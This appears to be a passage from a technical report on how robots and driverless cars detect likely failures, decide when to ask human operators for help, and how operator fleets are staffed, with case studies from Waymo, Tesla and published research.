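Conformal calibration needs at least 19 successful runs to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. With 15 runs, even setting the threshold at the highest score guarantees only a rate of at most 1 in 16, or about 6%. The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. A monitor that gave every run a random score would meet the same bound while catching almost no failures, so calibration can't make up for a score that does a poor job of separating failures from successes.

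Xu and colleagues vary the threshold during the run because a score that is normal while the arm reaches for a towel may be a bad sign while it folds the towel. They set the threshold at each moment by averaging the scores from successful runs and adding a margin wide enough that a new successful run will stay under the threshold from start to finish with probability 1 − α.

All of this assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. An OOD situation breaks that assumption because the calibration runs took place under familiar conditions. Suppose the highest score in each successful warehouse run follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The threshold that 5% of successful runs exceed is then about 13.3. If the company changes the lighting in a way that raises every score by 4 without affecting the robot's work, about 64% of successful runs will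 set off a false alarm. A change that lowered the scores would hide real failures.

Xu and colleagues saw the first of these effects on real robots. When they set thresholds from runs under familiar conditions and then crumpled the towel or changed its color, most detectors flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Setting new thresholds from successful runs under the new conditions helped, but a company can do this only once it knows that conditions have changed and has watched the robot succeed under them several times.

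*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) built *SAFE*-type monitors and tested them in simulation. It chose thresholds that gave false alarms on 5% of successful validation runs, but on held-out tasks the false alarm rate averaged 26.5%.

Retraining can cause the same problem. A new version of the policy computes different features from the same image, so a threshold based on the old features may no longer fit. Yu and colleagues ran 30 calibration trials at every stage. If a company skipped this step after a release, its handoff rate could jump or fall for reasons unrelated to how well the robots work.

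### Adjusting to human feedback

When a human helps a robot, the human's action shows how far off the robot's own plan was. Zhao and colleagues' method, ConformalDAgger, uses this feedback to correct the robot's uncertainty estimates while it works.

The software puts an interval around each action the robot plans. When a human provides an action, it checks whether that action falls inside the interval. If the human's action falls outside, the interval grows, and if it falls inside, the interval shrinks a little. When the interval is too wide, the robot requests help. In a simplified form, the update is

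q_new = q + (γ/p)·(err − α),

where q is half the interval's width, γ is a step size, err is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, α is the target share of misses and p is the probability of getting human feedback at that step. With α = 10%, a miss widens the interval nine times as much as a hit narrows it, so q settles down when about one human action in ten falls outside. If feedback arrives on only one step in five, dividing by p makes each piece of it count five times. Without feedback, q doesn't change.

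Zhao and colleagues prove that the share of misses approaches α in the long run, whatever process produced the data. Exchangeability is no longer needed, which is a real advantage for robots in a changing world, but the guarantee still depends on several conditions:

- The run has to be long. The proof concerns an average over many steps, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite. Their algorithm also resets the interval at the start of each episode.
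- The software has to know p. In the experiments, humans stepped in unprompted with a fixed probability of 20%. Real supervisors intervene mostly when something looks wrong, so the feedback would contain too many misses unless the software had a good model of when people step in.
- The human has to be right, because the method treats the human's action as the correct answer.

Even then, the guarantee covers only whether the human's action falls inside the interval. It doesn't limit the share of exceptions the robot misses or the share of its requests that are unnecessary.

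In simulation, the robot moved a cup to a goal, and in the fifth round the human began to prefer a different goal. The share of steps with human input immediately rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger, but reached only about 30% with an ensemble. In the whiteboard experiment, the robot also requested noticeably more help once the human switched to the zigzag, and it then learned a clearer zigzag.

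In both cases the human had changed their mind about the task. When Zhao and colleagues instead changed the robot's starting position, which is closer to encountering an unfamiliar object, ConformalDAgger did about as well as the ensemble. This is probably because the method adjusts its interval in response to human feedback. Until a human corrects a robot handling its first torn bag, the interval stays as narrow as it was for the previous bag.

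### Comparisons from 2026

Bhardwaj and colleagues made one of the wider comparisons of monitors, on a VLA called π0.5. They used 120 runs on a real arm and 600 simulated runs of six tasks. Half of the simulated runs were failures. They included their own monitor, the progress probe, which applies a simple linear formula to the VLA's internal features to estimate how much of the task remains. The probe's score rises when the robot falls behind the usual schedule.

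They report AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1. The table gives some of their results for whole runs in simulation. "New tasks" are tasks they had not trained the monitor on.

| Monitor | What it scores | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
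| *SAFE* (simpler version) | Learned signs of failure in the features | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Progress seen in the images | 0.922 | Not tested |
| Progress probe | Progress estimated from the features | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| logpZO | Density of the features | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| STAC | Conflict between successive plans | 0.477 | 0.482 |

The density score worked well on familiar tasks but lost most of its usefulness on new ones, while the monitors that track failure or progress remained useful. The VLA itself had trained on all six tasks, so the result shows how well a monitor transfers to new tasks, but is weaker evidence of how well it would recognize a situation new to the robot.

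STAC did no better than chance here, although it was the best of the earlier detectors in Yu and colleagues' tests. LogpZO did well on familiar tasks here but badly in their tests. Thresholds may explain part of the difference. AUROC measures only how well a score ranks the runs, whereas Yu and colleagues counted alarms, so logpZO may have ranked their runs reasonably well but had a threshold that was far too low. The policies and tasks also differed. A company would probably have to test several monitors on its own robots rather than pick one from published rankings.

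The results on the real arm are harder to interpret. Bhardwaj and colleagues report average step-by-step scores of 0.78 for the progress probe and 0.69 for logpZO. But the scores they list for the six tasks average 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for logpZO, which would put logpZO ahead. On pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26 when its training had included the task and 0.84 when it had not. They don't explain this difference.

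A monitor also has to raise its alarm early enough to act on. With thresholds that allowed false alarms on 5% of successful simulated runs, the best monitor at the halfway point had flagged 37% of the failed runs, and the best at the end had flagged 77%. In the warehouse example, where 2% of picks are exceptions, a monitor that caught 77% of exceptions and raised false alarms on 5% of normal picks would still produce about three false alarms for every exception it caught.

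*RESCUE* raises a more basic doubt about such scores. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, who had no new detector of their own to promote, studied 1,562 simulated runs with two VLAs. In all 262 failures, the robot ran out of time. Failed runs were therefore always the longest, and a "monitor" that only counted the steps so far scored 1.000. One real monitor, which measured how long the arm had gone without moving much, scored 0.979 over whole runs but only 0.637 when limited to the early part of each run.

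The same effect may inflate other results. Yu and colleagues also counted a run as failed when the robot missed a time limit, and the scores from FLOAT and the progress probe both tend to rise when a robot takes longer than usual. A timer can detect slow runs with almost no computation, and by the time it raises an alarm, the robot has wasted most of the run.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also estimated when each failure became hard to reverse. They restored the simulator to many points in a failed run and let the robot continue from each one several times. For one of the VLAs, 52 of 66 failures had no point from which they could be confident that the robot would succeed at least half the time if it continued. In the failures that did have such a point, every monitor they tested usually raised its alarm after the last such point. This partly reflects how early those points tended to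 come, since alarms at random times would also have been late in about 73% of cases for that VLA. A scripted recovery, in which the arm let go, backed off and tried again, raised the number of recoverable failures from 14 to 34. They did not test human help, which might have rescued more.

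## Deciding when to ask for help

Conformal calibration sets a monitor's threshold to limit false alarms. A company that pays for both failures and requests for help can instead set the threshold by comparing their costs.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the robot will fail if it carries on alone. If a human can reliably prevent the failure, the robot should ask when

p · (cost of a failure) > cost of a request.

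If a failure costs $20 and a request costs $0.25, the robot should ask whenever the risk of failure is above 0.25/20, or 1.25%. At exactly that risk, 79 of every 80 requests would be for tasks the robot would have completed correctly without help. A large share of false alarms therefore does not by itself mean that the threshold is badly set.

The threshold also depends on how quickly people answer. A worker who costs $30 an hour costs $0.25 for 30 seconds. If a better screen lets the worker answer in 6 seconds, a request costs only $0.05, and the robot should ask above a risk of 0.25%. Suppose the parcel arm's next 1,000 picks fall into three groups:

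| Picks | Risk of failure | Ask at $0.25 per request? | Ask at $0.05 per request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.1% | No | No |
| 80 | 1% | No | Yes |
| 20 | 30% | Yes | Yes |

With the faster screen, the arm hands off 100 picks instead of 20. Expected failures drop from 1.7 to 0.9, and the combined cost of failures and requests drops from $39 to $23. The increase in handoffs is intentional and involves no change to the policy.

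The rule needs a probability, but many alarm scores only rank situations from safer to riskier. Engineers can convert a score to a probability by checking how often the robot failed at similar scores. This takes a lot of data when the threshold is as low as 1.25%, because 80 attempts at that risk would include only about one failure.

### When the human may not help

A human can't rescue every attempt, so a more general rule compares the chance of success with help and without it. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) applies this rule to a robot that practices tasks and can ask a person for a reset after a failure. The rule uses earlier attempts to estimate how often the robot succeeds straight after a failure and how often from a fresh start. Each success is worth 50 seconds of robot time, and a requested reset took 8.8 seconds. If human and robot seconds count equally, the robot should ask only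 when a reset would raise its chance of success by more than 17.6 percentage points. If human time counts three times as much, the gain must exceed 52.8 points.

The human may also give a wrong answer. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, include this possibility in a simulation of a robot arm that has just failed at a task. The robot can choose a repair using its own diagnosis, or first ask a human what went wrong. It receives a penalty of 1 unit for the right repair, 11 in total for a wrong one, and 3 for a question. A scripted "human" names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time.

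If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, its average loss is 11 − 10p if it acts on the diagnosis and 6 − 1.5p if it asks first. The two are equal when p is about 59%. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because its average loss is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. One that is right 80% of the time should act, for an average loss of 3.0 instead of 4.8. If a question adds only 1 unit of loss, asking is better up to an accuracy of 82%. If it adds 10, asking is never better.

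Pathak and Krishna then gave this choice to six open vision-language models and varied the stated price of a question from 1 to 10. None of the models adjusted properly. Three asked every time at every price, while another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the price was low. Their stated confidence was no guide either, and one model reported 50 out of 100 for every dropped object. These models were fairly small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better, but Pathak and Krishna's advice to base the decision on measured accuracy and explicit costs seems sensible.

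Sometimes a robot can get information more easily from its own sensors than from a person. In the same simulation, a classifier could identify why an object had slipped from the gripper 99% of the time from force readings, but only about 55% of the time from camera images. A robot that checks its force sensors first could avoid many of these questions.

### Giving up control and taking it back

Current rules for switching control grew out of imitation learning, where each handoff also supplies training data. In the original DAgger method, an expert provides the right action for every state the robot visits, which is exhausting if the expert is a person. SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, reduces the number of queries. A small second network uses the driving policy's internal features to predict whether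 the policy's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a fixed threshold, and if so, the expert drives.

Zhang and Cho chose a threshold that marked about 20% of the initial training examples as unsafe. They tested the method in a racing simulator, where the expert was a program with direct access to the other cars' positions. After the initial training, the expert drove 7% of the time on empty test tracks and 11% of the time in traffic. The expert's share of the driving fell over further rounds of training, while the threshold stayed the same.

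SafeDAgger uses one threshold in both directions, so a robot close to it may hand control back and forth every few steps. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, count the cost of this as

burden = L·C + D,

where C is the number of switches in either direction, L is the time each switch takes and D is the number of actions the human performs. Time is in units of one action. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20L + 20, whereas two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40.

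LazyDAgger therefore uses two thresholds. The robot gives up control when the predicted disagreement rises above the higher one, and regains it only when the disagreement falls below the lower one. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 avoids constant switching in the same way. While the human is in control, the software can measure the disagreement by comparing the human's actions with the robot's proposed ones, instead of predicting it.

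Hoque and colleagues report that LazyDAgger made an average of 60% fewer control switches than SafeDAgger over three simulated tasks in which animal-like figures learned to move. The reductions were 79%, 56% and 46%, and a trained program took the human's place in all three tasks. The team also tested a real two-armed robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth, with a person helping through a point-and-click screen. Over ten trials with each method, LazyDAgger made 21 switches and SafeDAgger made 53, again a 60% reduction. LazyDAgger completed the task in eight of its ten trials, and SafeDAgger in two.

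However, the person performed 43 actions with LazyDAgger and 34 with SafeDAgger, so counting only handoffs would overstate how much LazyDAgger reduced the person's burden. Under the burden formula, LazyDAgger's burden was still lower as long as a switch took more than 0.28 times as long as an action.

### Asking about novelty and risk

Disagreement with a human doesn't always matter. A gripper crossing empty space can take many different paths, but one closing on a small object may fail if it is slightly off. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), also by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, replaces predicted disagreement with two tests, and the robot asks if either is positive:

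- The situation is novel, because five copies of the policy propose very different actions.
- The situation is risky, because a network trained on earlier attempts estimates a low chance of completing the task.

In simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. After training with ThriftyDAgger, it succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Removing either test lowered ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. ThriftyDAgger also took more human work during training, with about 44 human actions per successful episode compared with 13 for LazyDAgger.

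Ten people supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, they handled an average of 7.9 interventions per session and the robots completed 9.2 tasks, compared with 10.0 interventions and 5.1 tasks with LazyDAgger. On a real surgical robot routing a cable around four pegs, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts on its own and in all 15 when human help was available.

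### What a handoff budget does to the rate

ThriftyDAgger also changed how engineers set the thresholds. The supervisor specifies a budget, such as asking for help at 1% of time steps. The software then sets each threshold at the score that 1% of the robot's past states exceed, and recalculates it after every episode. In the ring task, novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, close to the 1% target.

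This is convenient for staffing, but it makes the handoff rate nearly useless as a measure of progress. Suppose a company budgets for 20 handoffs per 1,000 picks, and retraining reduces the exceptions from 20 to 5:

| Per 1,000 picks | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 20 | 5 |
| Handoffs | 20 | 20 |
| Real exceptions caught | 15 | 4 |
| False alarms | 5 | 16 |
| Missed exceptions | 5 | 1 |

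The robot has improved a lot, and the company benefits because fewer exceptions go unnoticed. But the handoff rate is still 2%, because the software has lowered the threshold to fill the budget. The rate would also stay at 2% if the policy got worse, and it would halve the same day if the company halved the budget. Hoque and colleagues suggest that a company might lower the budget at night, when fewer people are available, and set it higher during training than in deployment.

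The rate stays exactly flat only if the software recalculates the thresholds from recent states. ThriftyDAgger uses all the states the robot has visited, so a robot that now meets fewer difficult situations can make fewer requests than its budget allows. In the published results, requests per successful episode fell from 1.42 during training to 0.40 afterwards on the cable task, but rose from 0.88 to 1.35 on the ring task. The rise may be because the human was in control for much of the training, which left the robot fewer steps at which to ask.

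Under the cost rule, by contrast, the threshold stays at 1.25% as long as the two costs don't change. As the policy improves, fewer situations exceed that risk, so the handoff rate falls. Knowing whether a company holds the risk threshold or the number of requests constant therefore helps in interpreting its handoff figures.

### Learning when a human would step in

Later methods try to learn the decision itself. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* trains a network to predict when an expert would take over. The method, AIM for short, works as follows:

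1. An expert watches the first one or two runs and takes over when the robot's actions differ too much from their own.
2. The software labels the expert's actions −1, meaning no takeover is necessary. It labels the robot's proposed action in the same situation +1 if it differs too much from the expert's.
3. A network learns to predict these labels. It also learns to raise its score in the moments leading up to a likely takeover.
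4. From then on, the robot requests help when the score is above a threshold.

As the robot learns to act like the expert, fewer of its actions receive a +1, so the scores fall. After 2,000 training steps on a simple simulated road, the car asked for help only near some traffic cones and a roadblock, and by 4,000 steps it had stopped asking. A car trained with ThriftyDAgger was still asking at both places.

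AIM's threshold is also a percentile, however. The software keeps updating it to the score that 5% of the robot's recorded states exceed. Requests can still become rarer because the record includes states from early in training, and a more capable robot may seldom reach states that score as high as the worst early ones.

The main experiments used neural networks in place of human experts and simulations in place of real robots. The tasks were driving and finding a way through four rooms in a grid world. The paper cites the time involved and the variability of human results as reasons for not using people.

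| | AIM | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: success after training | 82% | 58% |
| Driving: share of training steps with expert help | 24% | 21% |
| Grid world: success after training | 63% | 42% |
| Grid world: share of training steps with expert help | 9% | 27% |

In driving, AIM produced a much better policy from about the same amount of expert help, but it didn't request help less often overall. It clearly reduced the share of help only in the grid world. AIM also assumes that the expert is always right. It labels actions by how much they differ from the expert's, so the objection to SafeDAgger, that some differences are harmless, applies to AIM too.

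In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a rule in simulation to consider both whether the robot is likely to make progress alone and whether human help is likely to improve matters. They then tested it with 20 people, who supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring an outdoor area while they also checked objects it had detected. Each person did one 10-minute session with the learned rule, one with fixed rules (such as an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds), and one with no alerts.

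The learned rule produced an average of 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17.0 for the fixed rules. With the learned rule, the robot explored 678 square meters instead of 596, and participants reported a lower workload. They also intervened successfully after 63% of alerts, up from 47%. Most participants were novices, so experienced operators might benefit less. The robot used the same navigation software throughout, so the 37% drop in alerts came entirely from better decisions about when to ask.

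### Ambiguous instructions

A robot may also need help because a person's instruction has more than one reasonable meaning. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a large language model lists four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns each option a probability. The software then discards every option whose probability is below a cutoff. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person for help.

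Suppose the cutoff is 20%, and the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 30%. Both are above the cutoff, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model had given that option 93%, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

Ren and colleagues set the cutoff by conformal calibration, typically on 400 example scenarios. The user chooses how often the robot should complete its tasks correctly, and a higher target lowers the cutoff, so the robot asks more questions. The calibration guarantees the chosen success rate if the human answers correctly and new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

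Pathak and Krishna describe two successors to KnowNo that, unlike KnowNo, account for the burden of asking a question. *Ask When It Pays* gives each question a penalty based on how much information an answer would provide to a robot searching for a goal. *ESearch-R1* uses reinforcement learning to choose between asking a person, consulting the robot's memory and going to look.

Retraining with more examples can make a torn bag familiar to a robot, but it may not help with an ambiguous instruction, because the robot still won't know what this particular person wants. Suppose a robot has learned from thousands of kitchens that 70% of people who say "the bowl" mean the larger one. If it always picks the larger bowl, it will be wrong 30% of the time, and more data of the same kind will only make that estimate more precise. With the costs used earlier, the robot should pick without asking only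 if more than 98.75% of people mean the same bowl.

Experience can still make some of these questions unnecessary. The robot may learn that a metal bowl shouldn't go in a microwave, or remember which bowl a customer chose last time. But that memory helps little with a new customer, and even a regular customer may want a different bowl tomorrow.

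## Routing requests to human operators

When a robot asks for help, the request has to reach someone who is free, understands the scene and knows how to answer. The most detailed public descriptions of this process are letters that seven US companies sent to Senator Markey in early 2026. The published file opens with the letter from the driverless-truck company Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The letters are the companies' own accounts, written in reply to an investigation.

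### While the robot waits

A truck on a freeway can't hold still until an answer comes, as a warehouse arm can, so Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. The robotaxi company Motional has its cars come to a safe stop before they request help, so most exchanges with operators happen while the car is stationary or moving very slowly. Engineers call the stable state that a car reaches by itself a minimal risk condition. If remote help doesn't solve the problem, Motional's car stays in that state, and the company may send someone to it.

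Waymo's cars remain in control while they wait for a human agent to reply. According to Waymo's letter, a car may ask even when it could confidently proceed, and it usually resolves its question before the agent replies. Such a request takes up some of the agent's time but doesn't delay the car. When the car needs the answer, it may have to stop and wait, which can block other traffic even if it is safe for the passengers.

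### From the queue to the answer

A Waymo request goes to a pool of agents in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. The software matches it with an available agent certified for that type of request. For the simplest requests, agents report whether a car is clean or occupied, while harder ones require them to provide a path around an obstacle.

Waymo sends collisions and other emergencies to its Event Response Team, a group of senior staff based entirely in the United States. They talk to riders and the police, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one such collision, in which a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

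Companies show their operators different information. Zoox's operators can see and hear what the car does, and can also see its planned next actions. Motional's operators see the view from the car's outside sensors and the car's proposed plan. They can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area.

The car then checks the answer against its surroundings. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car waited to follow a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, also lets its vehicles reject, adjust or delay a suggestion.

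A car can also stay stuck when it doesn't follow a human's suggestion. Attack of the Fanboy's *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot* describes a passenger's video, which the site could not verify, of a car stopped sideways across a road partway through a three-point turn. A Waymo representative told the passenger that the car was "not taking my suggestion" and that he would bring in another specialist.

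### Latency and remote driving

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way delay between car and agent as about 150 milliseconds for centers in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 2 meters in 150 milliseconds and 3.4 meters in 250. An answer usually takes a few seconds, mostly because the agent needs time to look at the scene and respond. Advice that a road is closed will usually still be correct after that time, but a steering command may not be.

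A median also doesn't reflect the slowest connections. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey obtained figures for worst-case one-way delay of 333 milliseconds from Zoox and 500 milliseconds from May Mobility. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that no research or federal standard sets a delay limit for remote assistance.

In its letter, Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. The operator can take over only if the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less and its software grants access, and can then drive at up to 10 miles per hour. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 meters during a 300-millisecond delay. Tesla gave Markey's office no latency figures, although latency matters more for its remote driving than for the advice that other companies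 provide.

The speed limit makes crashes less severe but hasn't prevented them. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two in Austin, both with a safety monitor aboard and no passengers. In July 2025 a remote operator drove a car up a curb and into a metal fence, and in January 2026 another drove into a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour. Tesla later reported another collision involving a remote operator, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a rate for these crashes without knowing how often its staff drive remotely.

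Waymo's Event Response Team agents have a limited tool for getting a stopped car off a high-speed road. They can prompt the car to move a short distance onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

### Which robot to help first

When several robots are waiting, the software has to decide which one gets the next free person. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied this problem for fleets that learn from the help they receive. Their method repeats the following steps:

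1. The software gives every robot a priority score.
2. A supervisor who is already helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, to avoid constant switching.
3. Each free supervisor goes to the robot with the highest score among those without help.
4. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

The team's preferred scoring rule, C.U.R., puts robots that have failed and need a reset first, then robots that are uncertain what to do, and then robots that seem likely to fail soon. At the start of training, however, the rule leaves failed robots idle while supervisors control other robots, which produces demonstrations to learn from.

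Hoque and colleagues compared such rules by their return on human effort:

ROHE = (M/N) · (total reward) / (1 + total human time),

where M is the number of supervisors and N the number of robots. In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and the unit of human time was 100 simulation steps. If 10 supervisors spend 199 units of time helping 100 robots to complete 1,000 tasks, the return is 0.1 · 1,000/200 = 0.5. If the robots complete as many tasks with 99 units of help, it rises to 1.0.

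The main experiments had 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, which were trained programs rather than people. A humanoid and a four-legged robot each learned to walk, and a robot hand learned to manipulate a cube. C.U.R. had the highest return in all three tasks, up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. But it didn't always produce the best policy. In later tests without further teaching, the cube policy trained with C.U.R. completed 6,033 tasks, while one trained by assigning supervisors at random completed 7,360.

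The team also varied the number of supervisors. With only one for 100 robots, the walking robots fell faster than the supervisor could reset them, so many of them lay idle. Constant resets left the supervisor little time for the teaching that would have made falls rarer. The robots completed more walking tasks with 25 or 50 supervisors than with 10, but the return on human effort was highest with 10.

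Figures from the later test indicate how large this trap can be. A humanoid policy trained only on demonstrations collected in advance needed 11,925 resets in 10,000 steps. Each reset takes a supervisor five steps, so the resets alone would keep about six supervisors busy. The policy trained with C.U.R. needed 289 resets, which would take about a seventh of one supervisor's time. A company that starts with too few supervisors may never get its robots to the point where that few are enough.

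Results with real robots were less decisive. When two of the researchers helped four arms push cubes across a table, C.U.R. beat the alternatives by only a small margin. The method also assumes that supervisors understand each new scene immediately and switch between robots without delay, which real operators can't do.

### How many operators a fleet needs

Suppose a fleet has 600 robots, each of which asks for help once an hour, and an answer takes one minute on average. That makes 600 minutes of work per hour, enough to keep 10 operators busy without a break. The fleet would need more than 10 operators because requests arrive unevenly. A queue builds up while everyone is busy, and 10 operators would have no spare time to clear it.

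The Erlang C formula, which call centers use, gives the share of requests that have to wait. If a is the load (10 here) and c the number of operators, define

A = (aᶜ / c!) · c / (c − a).

Then

P(wait) = A / (A + Σ aᵏ/k!),

where the sum runs from k = 0 to c − 1. The terms in the sum represent states in which at least one operator is free, and A represents all the states in which everyone is busy.

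| Operators | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 68% | 60 seconds |
| 12 | 45% | 30 seconds |
| 13 | 29% | 20 seconds |
| 15 | 10% | 12 seconds |

The formula assumes that any operator can take any request, which may not be true if operators need certification. If the company splits its 12 operators into two groups of six, each certified for half of the requests, the share of requests that wait rises from 45% to 59% and the average wait doubles to a minute. Waits increase because one group may have a queue while someone in the other has nothing to do.

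More importantly, the formula assumes that requests arrive independently, so one robot's request doesn't make another's more likely. This is reasonable for torn bags in different warehouses, but not for cars driving into the same storm. The formula also assumes a steady average rate of requests.

If requests quadruple, 40 arrive each minute, but the 13 operators can answer only 13 of them. Under the formula, the queue grows without limit. In a real fleet it would level off, because a robot that has stopped to wait makes no new requests. With 600 robots, about 200 would be stopped after ten minutes. In the end, about 405 would be stopped and 195 working, and each new request would wait half an hour.

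### The San Francisco power failure

Some Waymo cars stopped during San Francisco's power cut of December 20, 2025, which affected nearly a third of the city. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may cross. A car that asks waits at the intersection until the agent replies.

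Some traffic signals were out by noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began to recall some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked faster to park the cars or bring them back. It resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

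Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, a figure the California committee later cited. The car drove away by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and someone retrieved it by hand after the rest, at most 63. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had to move a car.

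Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stops were due to ordinary congestion or other drivers' behavior, not to waiting for answers about dark signals. But the count leaves out every wait of less than two minutes. The filing doesn't disclose the number of requests or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't calculate how many more agents Waymo would have needed.

Waymo has since made two changes to address such surges. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, which should let staff respond sooner than they did that evening. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmation requests. Marking the area seems better than hiring enough people for the worst evening, since one human decision can replace hundreds of nearly identical answers. Zoox limits demand by monitoring how busy its operators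 are and making fewer robotaxis available when necessary.

Marking blackouts won't help with other events that affect many cars at once, such as floods. Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026 after cars blocked flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

A lower average request rate can leave a company less prepared for a surge. Suppose training halves the ordinary requests in the 600-robot fleet. Seven operators would then provide roughly the same service as 13 did before, with 32% of requests waiting. If a power failure still produces 40 requests per minute, the smaller staff can answer only 7 of them. To keep up, the company would need more than 40 people, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day. Unless the company can reduce the surge, its staffing therefore depends mainly on peak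 demand.

### When the answer is wrong

A fast answer can still be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the school bus case that Markey's office cited, which happened in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. An empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it, as state law requires.

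Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, the agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and there was no crash. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

Waymo had issued a recall in December to update its software, after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In the January case, the car was right to stop at first. If it would have stayed put without asking an agent, its request was a false alarm, with consequences far more serious than a few seconds of the agent's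 time.

Markey's staff asked whether the agent had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection caused the mistake. The NTSB says the agent was in Novi, Michigan, so the mistake didn't come from one of Waymo's overseas centers. A slow connection also seems unlikely to have caused it, since the bus still had its stop arms out when the car moved.

The car's right to reject advice didn't help here. A car can check a suggested path for obstacles, but it is harder to check the answer to a question that it asked because it was unsure. It could, however, weigh the answer against its own estimate. Suppose a car is 99% sure that the bus's signals are active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. The two ways in which the agent could come to say "no" have these probabilities:

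- signals active, agent wrong: 0.99 · 0.02 = 1.98%
- signals inactive, agent right: 0.01 · 0.98 = 0.98%

If the first agent answers "no", there is still about a 67% chance (1.98/2.96) that the signals are active. The car should stay where it is and perhaps ask a second agent. If it always obeyed the first agent, it would be wrong 2% of the time instead of 1%. The NTSB does not report how confident the Waymo car was, so we can't conclude from this example that the car should have ignored the agent.

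The 600-robot fleet makes 14,400 requests in a day of continuous operation, so operators who are right 99.9% of the time would still give about 14 wrong answers. Waymo says it measures agents on both correctness and handling time, reviews samples of their work, and suspends an agent's certification after a mistake until they have retrained. A second opinion would catch some errors, but two people looking at the same unclear image may well make the same mistake.

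### Fewer cases, harder cases

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation tends to leave human operators with the hardest parts of a job while taking away the everyday practice that kept them skilled. If this holds for robot fleets, remote operators will get fewer and harder requests as policies learn the easy cases, and will be less prepared for them.

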